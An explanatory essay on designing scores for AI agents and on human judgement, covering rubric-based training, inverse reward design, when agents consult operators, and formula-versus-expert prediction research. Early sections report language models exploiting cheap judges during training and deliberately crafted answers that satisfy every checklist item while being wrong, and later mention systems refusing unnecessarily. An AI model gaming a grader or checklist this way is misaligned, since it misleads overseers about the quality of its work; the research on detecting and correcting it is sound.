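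The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't show how common such behaviour is, although few people would defend the examples. The videos weren't a reliable check either. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had finished its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for a robot arm's simple jobs, but at only 0.26 for the humanoid, partly because people can't easily judge speed by eye. They also can't see force, so a separate measure for a physical robot needs sensor readings as well as human opinions.

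### Changing the checklist during training or before it

Researchers have used rubrics for language models to test corrections against a separate measure. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on medical and scientific checklists, with a cheap judge supplying the points. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company, costing about 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions. For the largest model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers kept rising, up to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges wouldn't explain these opposite trends.

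Their correction removes a random part of each checklist at every training step, so no single criterion is sure to earn the model points. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model and subject | Full checklist | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
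|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered these averages, but it slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the largest model fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full checklist and by 16.4 points with half of it removed. The peaks themselves were close, at 67.5 and 69.8. A developer who had watched the stronger judge and stopped training near the peak would have done better than one who used dropout and carried on. (Because of the optimizer's curse, the developer would need fresh questions to learn how good the chosen model really was.)

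Random removal is less effective when a checklist has several similar criteria. If three criteria all require a clear summary, and each has a 50% chance of removal, the chance of removing all three together is only 12.5%. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raises that chance to 50%, and the stronger judge's scores improved further.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for missing criteria before training begins, since dropout can't add them. A language model writes a bad answer that still meets every item on the checklist. In one example, the checklist only requires the capital of France, and the answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. Once a judge confirms the fault, the system rewrites the checklist. It keeps the new version only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that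 the other valid criteria are still covered. The system repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the finished checklists on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The checklists scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for checklists that a model wrote in one attempt. The figure fell to 72.8% when the system wrote trial answers without trying to exploit the checklist, so the deliberate attacks seem to account for much of the gain. Models trained on the attacked checklists did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

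The same language model wrote the attacks, judged whether they were really bad and made the repairs, so it may have overlooked the same faults each time. The accuracy figures measure how well a checklist ranks existing answers, which is easier than withstanding a model that trains against it for hundreds of steps. The evidence for dropout is more direct on that point, because the researchers followed the decline during training. A developer could use both methods, since the repairs improve the checklist and dropout changes how training uses it.

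### Treating the points as evidence

Another correction changes how the agent interprets its table. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have the agent treat the stated points as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The agent works out which other tables could have led the designer to write this one, and acts cautiously in new situations where those tables score actions differently.

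Suppose the drone's designer tested the table only on missions without horses. A designer who wanted to deduct 10 points a minute would probably have noticed the drone taking too long in those tests, so the −1 for each minute is good evidence of what the designer wants. The missing entry for horses is not good evidence that the designer doesn't mind frightening them, because the tests would have looked the same whether the right penalty was 0, 10 or 50 points. A drone that treats these three penalties as equally likely expects to lose 20 points by flying over the herd, so it won't do so to save one minute.

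Designers also have to choose how cautious the drone should be. If flying over the horses saved 30 minutes, a drone that uses the average of 20 would cross, while one that prepares for the worst case of 50 would go round. The second drone protects the horses but takes 30 minutes longer, and a casualty may not have that long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments suggest that their method can reduce side effects and reward hacking. Booth and colleagues' results also support its premise, because many of the experts' tables were right for easy layouts but wrong for hard ones. But Knox and colleagues point out that such methods have usually assumed a list of attributes and learned only the weights. If a drone can't recognize horses, such a method can't represent uncertainty about how much weight to give them.

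Later work gives the designer more to do. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers set points for one environment at a time, and a program combines their point tables into a range of likely true ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for the situations most useful to show the designer, such as a road with only two other cars where the existing points made a self-driving car crash. In tests with a simulated designer, this led to better points than choosing situations at random or by how difficult they looked, but real designers don't always answer as consistently as the simulated one.

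Shan and Shao apply a similar idea to language models, describing a reward that averages over several possible checklists for the same question. Dropout approximates this average by sampling from the existing criteria.

### When to ask a person

An agent that keeps several possible tables can estimate when a question is worth the delay. Suppose the penalty for losing the drone is equally likely to be 100 or 900. The gorge is worth +35 in the first case and −45 in the second, for an average of −5, so without asking, the drone should search the field for +20. If it asks first, it can choose the gorge when the penalty is 100 and the field when it is 900, for an average of 27.5. That is 7.5 points more than it would get without asking, so if each minute of delay loses a point, the drone should wait up to seven and a half minutes for an answer. If the field were better under both penalties, the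 drone would have no reason to ask.

The operator should see the chances used to calculate the scores: a 60% chance of a find with a 10% risk of losing the drone, or a 30% chance of a find with no risk. The totals alone would hide the trade-off the operator has to judge. If nobody replies in time, the drone can search the field, which scores higher than going home under either penalty.

This calculation can't make the drone ask about a result that none of its tables include. An agent with poor forecasts may also fail to ask when it should, like the controller in ToolSandbox that almost never asked the user a question. The designer therefore needs some fixed rules for handing over the decision, whatever the scores. The drone should ask if it detects something its tables don't cover, or if every option breaks a safety limit. It should also ask before taking an action it can't undo if that action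 scores best under some of the tables its operators consider reasonable but not under others.

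## How human judgement depends on context

A person who takes over a decision from the drone will rarely add up points. Psychologists have found that people often choose without comparing options, and that they change their method to suit the problem. The same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. This variation reflects both good judgement and error, so a designer who wants an agent to choose as people do has to decide which parts to copy.

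### Recognising a familiar situation

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 American fire officers who averaged 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 difficult incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 points where an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works. Officers compared options at only 18 points, eight of them during a week-long fire at an oil pumping station that was unlike anything the crews had seen. At the other 11, they had to invent a course of action. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

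The researchers called this recognition-primed decision making. The situation brings one action to mind. If the commander has doubts, he imagines carrying it out, then adopts it, adjusts it or moves on to the next idea. A scoring agent starts by listing its options, but this model's main claim is that experience can make the first option people think of a plausible one, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a summary on Klein's website.

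In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign at a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The standard rescue harness fastens at the front, but she was face down, and turning her over would have put all three in danger. The commander rejected the harness and thought of a strap, which had the same fault. He then remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and ordered one. He decided in less than a minute and never compared one option with another. But ladder belts are made to fit over thick coats, so the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better.

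The interviews are limited evidence. Eleven of the incidents were more than three years old. The officers often couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers suggested some, including options that only a novice would consider. The share of decisions made without comparing options therefore depends partly on what the researchers counted as a decision. The researchers also didn't assess whether the decisions were correct.

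Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, relied less on commanders' memory. They fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 commanders in six British fire services and filmed 33 incidents. They then coded what the commanders did as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Under national guidance, commanders were expected to follow those steps in that order. But at their first filmed incidents, 78% of the moves away from assessment went straight to action. The pattern was similar at low-risk incidents with plenty of time, so haste can't fully explain it. However, with only 9 to 13 incidents of each type, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The commanders showed little sign of anticipating what would happen next. That fits poorly with the idea that they mentally rehearse actions they are unsure about, although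 a camera and a later interview could both miss a quick thought.

### Discarding options one attribute at a time

When people have several options, they may narrow the list instead of scoring each option. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky described a method called elimination by aspects. The chooser takes one attribute, usually an important one, discards every option that falls short on it, and repeats this with other attributes until one option is left. *Elimination by aspects*, an online reference entry, gives the example of a traveller who first removes all hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews. The traveller would reject a two-star hotel on the beach at the first step, even if it had the best reviews in town. Each cut-off works like a veto, but the result can depend on the order of the attributes, because the traveller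 may have only one hotel left before reaching the reviews.

Tversky's theory also predicts how often people will choose each option. When there are only two, it gives the same formula as an earlier model by Frank Restle, which *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of university lecture slides, sets out:

chance of choosing A = v(A only) / [v(A only) + v(B only)]

Here v(A only) is the total value of the features that A has and B lacks. Features that both options share don't affect the choice. Suppose a week in Paris and a week in Rome each have features worth 100 that the other lacks, so people choose each half the time. Adding a voucher worth 1 to the Paris trip raises its share to 101/201, or 50.2%. But if the choice is between Paris with the voucher and Paris without it, the voucher is the only difference, and everyone chooses the trip with the voucher. A model in which the chance of choosing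 an option depends only on the gap between two total scores can't make both predictions, because the voucher creates the same gap each time.

Klein and colleagues considered this method for their fire officers and rejected it. It requires several options at the start, and it stops when one is left, even if that option would fail on an attribute nobody has checked yet.

### Changing method with time and goals

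In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) asked when each decision method is worth its effort. They programmed ten methods, ran them on thousands of random problems, and measured effort by counting elementary steps such as reading a number or comparing two. A method scored 1 for accuracy if it did as well as a full weighted sum and 0 if it did no better than choosing at random.

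Without a time limit, choosing the option that was best on the most important attribute scored about 0.9 when the weights were very unequal, and took about 40% as much work as the weighted sum. When the researchers stopped every method after 50 steps, the weighted sum's score fell as low as 0.2 in one setting because it had scored only some of the options. On the largest problems, it needed an average of 400 steps. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 and was the most accurate method in three of the four settings. Because the weighted sum was the standard of accuracy, the simulation can show how well shortcuts imitate it, but not whether the weighted sum itself is right.

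The researchers then tested whether people adapt in the same way. Students chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99, and had a chance to play one of their choices for real money. The computer hid each number behind a box that opened when the student moved the mouse to it, and recorded which boxes they opened and in what order. Sixteen students had a 15-second limit on half the problems, and ten others had a 25-second limit.

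| Measure | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Shift towards comparing one attribute at a time | – | Slight | – | None |

Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then skip less important information, and change method only as a last resort. They infer this order from comparing two small groups, and the change of method with a 15-second limit had borderline statistical significance. The evidence is firmer that people adapt to how likely the outcomes are. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, students compared options attribute by attribute far more than when the probabilities were similar, even though the amount of information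 was the same.

People also adapt to their goals, though not always well. *When time is money* reports experiments in which delay reduced the payoff. Some participants were told to aim for accuracy and others to save effort, and those who aimed for accuracy had lower expected payoffs.

### Facts that count on both sides

The fire officers changed their minds about particular facts as well as methods. At a fire in a chemical plant, a commander had his crew spray water on nearby tanks until they were too cool to explode, then shut the water off and switch to foam, because water would have diluted the foam. At a house fire, attacking from the back might have been faster, but it would have driven the flames further into the house. The commander said attacking from the back could be right if the house were empty or if the buildings next door were in danger.

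The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), that reasons in general depend on context. On this view, which he calls holism, a consideration that favours an action in one case may be neutral in another, or count against it. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. If I then learn that you stole it from the library, my having borrowed it from you may no longer be a reason to return it to you. The opposing view, atomism, is that a reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. A points table with fixed weights treats every attribute this way.

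A designer can avoid many of these reversals by following the textbook advice to score results instead of methods. At the chemical plant, an explosion or a spreading fire is bad throughout, so the weights can stay the same. An agent that predicts how water will affect each will turn the hoses on and off at the right times.

Some reversals remain even among results. People's enjoyment usually counts in favour of an action, but enjoyment of someone else's pain seems to make the action worse. The designer can respond by scoring only harmless enjoyment. Dancy doubts that the list of such qualifications ever ends. He also thinks they are conditions that let a fact count as a reason, not parts of the reason itself. Critics including Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge answer that reasons can depend on context and still follow general principles, provided the principles state the conditions. A designer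 doesn't need to settle this dispute for a small task with a few known conditions, but it matters more for an agent that will meet situations its designer hasn't thought of.

### Options that shouldn't matter

Human choices also change with facts that seem irrelevant. In an experiment published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered a second group the same two options and a plainly worse pen. Only 2% chose the worse pen, but 46% chose the elegant one. This is called the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when people are also offered something clearly worse than it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported it in 1982.

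If each option had its own score, even one that varied from person to person, adding an option could reduce the number of people who chose the elegant pen but never increase it. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) review how far people obey principles of this kind, including independence from irrelevant alternatives, and conclude that many of the violations are related. Shafir and his colleagues (1993) contrast theories based on values with theories in which people look for reasons to choose. On the second kind of theory, the worse pen gives people a reason to choose the elegant pen, because the elegant pen is obviously better than another option and the $6 isn't.

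The pen experiment is weak evidence by itself. With a little over 100 people in each group, a difference of ten percentage points would arise by chance about one time in eight. In 2014 Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to repeat the effect, of which only 11 produced a reliable one. Chance alone would give two or three in the predicted direction, so the effect probably exists but is far from general. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in the same year that the effect appeared mainly when every attribute was a number, and usually vanished when people saw a photograph or tasted the product. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it should appear only when people notice that one option is worse than another and don't already have a strong preference.

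Scoring agents can make a similar mistake if their designer rescales each attribute to run from the worst present option to the best. Suppose time has a fixed weight of 55 and disturbance to households has 45:

| Flight plan | Minutes | Households disturbed | Score if only A and B are available | Score if C is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 72.5 |
| C | 60 | 60 | – | 36 |

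Adding plan C makes the agent switch from A to B, even though C is worse than B in both respects. C doubles the range of times, which halves the value of each minute. Adjusting the weights to the new range, as swing weighting requires, gives A 71 points and B 64.5, so the agent stays with A.

### Trades people refuse and options they can't rank

Some trades offend people even when someone only considers them. In a study published in 2000, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues told participants about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a five-year-old's liver transplant or on other things the hospital needed. Participants thought worse of him if he chose the child after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant, long thought made participants think better of him. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off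 and the second a tragic one.

A single score conflicts with such refusals because enough gains can offset any finite penalty, even one for a death. A veto prevents that, but the designer has to accept losing the gains it rules out. People's refusals also may not be a reliable guide to where vetoes belong. Public agencies already assign a monetary value to preventing a death when they decide which roads to improve. Tetlock also found that many people who were outraged by a market in organs objected less when told that it would save lives and that the poor would get help. People seem to be angry at the director for thinking so long because of what it reveals about his character, and that reaction may not carry over to a program that routinely calculates a score for every option.

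In other cases people are willing to compare two options but can't say which is better. Abel and colleagues give the example of a walk on the beach and breakfast, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. But naming the respect doesn't always help. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may find neither better overall. If the two were equally good, an extra £500 a year in law should settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think one career may be better without the person knowing it, or that "better" has no sharp boundary.

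A single score can't represent this, because it satisfies completeness, the assumption that any two options are either ranked or tied. If law and music both score 5.5, even the smallest raise puts law ahead. A designer can use a range of weights instead. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 3 for fulfilment, music scores the reverse, and the weight on security can be anything from 40% to 60%, with the rest on fulfilment. Music leads 6 to 5 when the weight on security is 40%, and law leads by the same margin when it is 60%. Raising law's security score to 8.1 doesn't change which option leads at either end of the range, so the agent treats the choice as open before and after the raise.

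When neither option is better, an agent needs some other way to choose, and careless choices can leave it worse off. It might swap a law career with an extra £500 for a music career, since neither is better, and later swap music for law without the £500. Neither swap looks wrong by itself, but the agent ends up £500 worse off than when it started. It can avoid this by remembering what it has already turned down.

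### Writing context into the weights

A defender of scoring can reply that a tally still works if its weights vary with the situation. For example, a drone's noise disturbs people on a routine patrol, so it might lose 2 points. In a search for a lost hiker who is conscious, the hiker can hear the drone and know to wave, so the noise might earn 3. A table with one weight for each situation reproduces this reversal exactly. It can also give time more weight as night approaches, or apply a veto when people are below.

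Setting weights separately for every situation is difficult because there are so many situations. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is dark, allow 1,024 combinations, so a table of weights for four attributes would need 4,096 entries. The designer could instead give each attribute one basic weight and let each fact raise or lower it by a fixed amount, which takes only 44 numbers. But then darkness would change the weight for noise by the same amount whatever the other facts were, while according to holism, the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

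A table that distinguishes enough situations can reproduce any pattern of choices that ranks the available actions in each one. This makes the reply hard to refute, but it also means that the table no longer explains anything. It would reproduce the pen experiment too, if "a worse pen is on offer" counted as a different situation. A program that learns its weights from human choices might well treat it as one, and so copy the error along with the good judgement.

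The options on offer can't be left out either, because they are sometimes relevant. In an old example from decision theory, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak. When he hears that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, he changes to steak, because a kitchen that attempts frogs' legs can probably cook a steak properly. Like the people who saw the worse pen, he is responding to an option he doesn't want, but he has learned something from it. No formula for adding points can distinguish these cases, so somebody has to decide whether a new option carries information.

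### Identifying the objectives first

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, May 2026) proposes making this decision a separate step for AI assistants and agents. Before optimizing, the system works out which objectives apply in the context, which of them are strict limits, whose interests count, how certain it needs to be and when it should consult a person. It then discards every action that breaks a limit and uses an ordinary score to pick the best of the rest. The actions it can choose include asking a question, refusing and passing the matter to a person, for example when every other action breaks a limit or when it can't tell which limits apply.

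Zhou and colleagues give a short proof against fixed weights. Suppose an assistant can summarise a document at once, which scores 9 for helpfulness and 8 for clarity, or ask for permission first, which scores 3 and 8. If the document belongs to the user, the assistant should summarise it at once. If it contains another person's private data, the assistant should ask first. The four scores are the same in both cases, so any fixed weighted sum of them must rank the two actions the same way and be wrong in one case. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that adding the missing fact to the scores would solve the problem, but they think the hard part is knowing which facts to add.

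They would accept a single score for a given task if it ranked actions much as human judges do, rarely led to a broken limit, and got only slightly worse on both counts under difficult conditions. The designer sets the threshold for each requirement. Writing code that has to pass a set of tests might qualify, but giving medical advice probably wouldn't.

Zhou and colleagues propose a framework but report no test of it. They describe a test that researchers could run, using pairs of requests that look alike but call for different behaviour, such as drafting an email and sending it. The test would measure how often the system identified the right objectives and limits, how often it broke a limit, and how often it refused or held back unnecessarily. Until someone runs this test, there is no evidence that the extra step beats a good single score. SURE-Act also showed that a system may not ask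 questions even when they are among its possible actions.

The step that identifies the objectives can also fail. If it mistakes a dangerous request for a harmless one, the system doesn't apply its limits. The opposite mistake makes the system refuse to help with something ordinary. The paper warns that this step may fail on unfamiliar tasks, and it leaves open who has the authority to define the objectives and how the people affected could challenge them.

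## When a tally does better than human judgement, and when worse

Adapting to context doesn't make human judgement more accurate than a tally. Researchers have tested this for a century by giving a formula and an expert the same case and checking later which predicted the outcome better. The sociologist Ernest Burgess ran an early test for the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. As Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as whether he had held a job, scored each one 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

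Burgess also compared his tally with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men:

| Source of the prediction | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, with ten points or more predicting success | 86% | 51% |

The tally did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

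### Formula against expert

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected the studies of this kind in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that the formula would never do worse than the expert when both had the same data and there were only a few possible outcomes. A review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, on outcomes such as college grades, throat infections and staff leaving their jobs. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. Recht gives similar figures for a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which covered 48 predictions. The formula did better in 52% of them, the expert in 10%, and the two were close in 38%.

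Recht argues that the rules of the contest largely determine this result. If 100 prisoners have identical records and 80 of them will reoffend, the best policy is to predict that all of them will, which is right 80 times. An expert who tries to pick out the other 20 using only the same records will be right about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

The same holds for predictions in the form of probabilities. If a fraction q of the group reoffends, and each forecast p loses points equal to its squared error, the average loss is

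q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p = q, so the best forecast for everyone in the group is the group's rate. A formula built from past rates will therefore be hard to beat on average, as long as the future resembles the past. Real formulas only estimate those rates, and some use too few attributes or out-of-date records. An expert may also know something that isn't in the data.

### Equal and random weights

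A formula can beat experts even if nobody has worked out good weights for it. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reports that he and Bernard Corrigan tested random weights. They fixed only the direction of each attribute in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, counted in a student's favour. They then drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of five datasets. The table shows how closely each kind of prediction correlated with the true outcome, where 1 is a perfect match.

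| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
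| Value assigned to an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. In three of four cases they also beat weights that researchers had fitted to past outcomes. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, and Dawes says it can take 15 or 20 cases per attribute before they outperform equal ones. The grade data fell short of that, with 90 students for 10 attributes. Fitted weights did best on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients for 11 attributes. The admissions committee's 0.19 is less reliable than some other figures in the table because it is based on only 23 students.

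The "model of the judge" is a weighted sum fitted to the judge's own ratings. It reproduces the judge's usual policy but predicts better than the judge because it always gives the same rating to the same facts. Suppose the judge's usual policy would correlate at 0.50 with students' grades, but the judge's ratings correlate at only 0.66 with that policy because of mood and distraction. If mood and distraction are unrelated to the grades, the ratings will correlate with the grades at 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33. That would explain the gap in the Illinois row.

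Since random weights did about as well as the judges' own, the judges' skill apparently lay in choosing what to look at. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recording various features and rating overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

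Different weights often give nearly the same ranking. Take two attributes on the same scale, with correlation r between them. One formula counts the first attribute twice and the other counts the second twice. The correlation between the two totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If the attributes are unrelated, the two totals correlate at 0.80. If the attributes correlate at r = 0.5, that rises to 0.93, so it hardly matters which formula a college uses for applicants whose grades and test scores tend to go together. But at r = −0.5 the totals correlate at only 0.50, and at r = −0.8 they don't correlate at all.

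Dawes limits his result to attributes that aren't negatively correlated, which matters for a scoring agent. Once the agent has discarded every flight plan that is worse in all respects than some other plan, the remaining plans involve trade-offs. If only time and damage count, a faster plan in this group always does more damage. The choice then depends on the weights, as it did in the swing-weighting example, so equal weights are no longer a safe default.

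Equal weights also need comparable scales. Dawes describes one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers puts the first applicant ahead by almost 70 points, and the grades make practically no difference. Dawes gives the range for serious applicants as 500 to 800 on the test and 3.0 to 4.0 for grades. If each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the second applicant comes out ahead, with 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 against 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13.

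A tally can also help people who disagree reach a decision. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which results mattered: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those results. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the results, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were worse overall than some other bullet, and that any weights would have selected one of the eight. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from separating the facts about bullets from the dispute over policy.

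### Doctors and blood clots

Experts have a better record in medical studies. Before ordering a scan for a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, a doctor estimates how likely one is from an overall impression or with a point score. The Wells score gives 3 points if the doctor thinks other diagnoses are less likely than an embolism, 1.5 for a heart rate above 100, 1 for coughing up blood, and so on. Hendriksen, Lucassen and colleagues observe in *Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism in Primary Care* (2016) that doctors commonly use their own estimate instead.

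One study compared the two approaches in 1,038 French and Belgian emergency patients, 31% of whom had an embolism. According to a summary by the New England Journal of Medicine, the doctors, some of them still in training, recorded their impressions at the time, and researchers calculated the scores afterwards. The first row of the table gives the chance that a patient with an embolism received a higher risk rating than a patient without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.50.

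| Measure | Doctor's impression | Wells score | Revised Geneva score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to rank patients by risk | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Embolisms among patients rated low risk | 7.6% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| Share of patients rated high risk | 24% | 7% | 10% |

The doctors did better than the Wells score at both ends of the risk scale. They put more patients in the high-risk group, and 72% of those patients had an embolism, compared with 58% of the patients the Wells score put there.

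This is consistent with Meehl, because the doctor and the score had different data. The doctor had seen the patient and could use anything that seemed relevant, while each score was restricted to its own list. A doctor's judgement may also improve a score. In *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?*, a 2025 comparison, the Wells score did better than two others, and the researchers suggest that its item for the doctor's own judgement may be the reason. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, finds that experienced doctors' impressions are about as accurate as the scores, but its conclusion about inexperienced doctors is less certain.

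The same pattern appears beyond embolisms. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with formulas at predicting how patients would fare. The typical ranking score was 0.73 for formulas and 0.71 for doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the formula, 35 favoured the doctor and 58 showed no significant difference. But 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so we can't tell from these counts which is better.

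Formulas did have an advantage in calibration, which measures whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Only four studies compared calibration, but it is essential for an agent that multiplies probabilities by points. Suppose the chance of losing the search drone is 2%, 5% and 10% in three places, and an experienced pilot estimates it at 10%, 25% and 50%. The pilot ranks the places in the right order, but if the third is the gorge, an agent using the pilot's estimate will score it at 60 − 100 − 15 = −55 instead of +25 and will search somewhere else.

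Some apparent differences in accuracy arise because a tally and a person use different thresholds for acting. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) gives this as the likely explanation for differences between rules and doctors in diagnosis. A doctor who sends half of all patients for a scan will miss fewer embolisms than a rule that sends a third, even if both rank the patients equally well. Which is preferable depends on how many points a missed embolism should lose compared with a needless scan.

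### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example of when a person should overrule the formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The formula still gives a 90% chance because it is based on past Fridays, none of which involved a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero.

Experts see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Meehl proposed recording every exception an expert claims, too, and counting how often the expert is right. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an expert reverses ten of its predictions. If eight of those ten were wrong, accuracy rises to 96%. If only two were wrong, it falls to 84%. When a prediction is yes-or-no and both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the formula helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks.

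The break-even point changes when some errors lose more points than others. If stopping a flight that would have crashed saves 200 points, and stopping a good one loses 25, an operator's interventions raise the net score as long as more than one in nine prevents a crash. An operator who is usually wrong can therefore still be worth having, but the rescue service needs to know how often the stopped flights would have crashed. That is hard to observe, although a simulator could help.

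Experts who can override a formula may do worse than the formula alone, even if seeing its answer improves their judgement. Suppose a formula classifies 80% of cases correctly, while clinicians classify 60% correctly from the same data and 70% when they also see the formula's answer. Seeing the answer helps them, but they would do better still by copying it. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts would sometimes do better to use a simple formula and accept its result.

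Institutions have found that advice hard to follow. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had been found to do better. Any formula that is right 90% of the time will make some errors that look foolish, and people notice these more easily than the larger number of errors they would have made without it.

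A designer can instead include the expert's opinion as another attribute in the formula, as the Wells score does, but this doesn't always help. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) tested predictions of which patients would stop injuring themselves. A statistical model was right for 67% of patients and the therapists for 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the therapists' predictions were added to the model, it was right for 65%. The therapists may have had little information that the model lacked, whereas an emergency doctor sees a good deal that isn't in the Geneva score.

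### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein led the research on fire officers who recognise what to do without comparing options. In 2009, after several years of discussion, they published an account of when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They agreed that the situation must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

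Fires and sick infants meet the first condition, because a building usually shows signs before it collapses and a baby before an infection becomes severe. Share prices and distant political events don't, so people learn very little from long experience of them. Chance alone isn't an obstacle. A good poker player often loses a hand, but the signs are reliable enough for skill to show over many hands.

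Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of typhoid came true because he was spreading the disease himself. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients.

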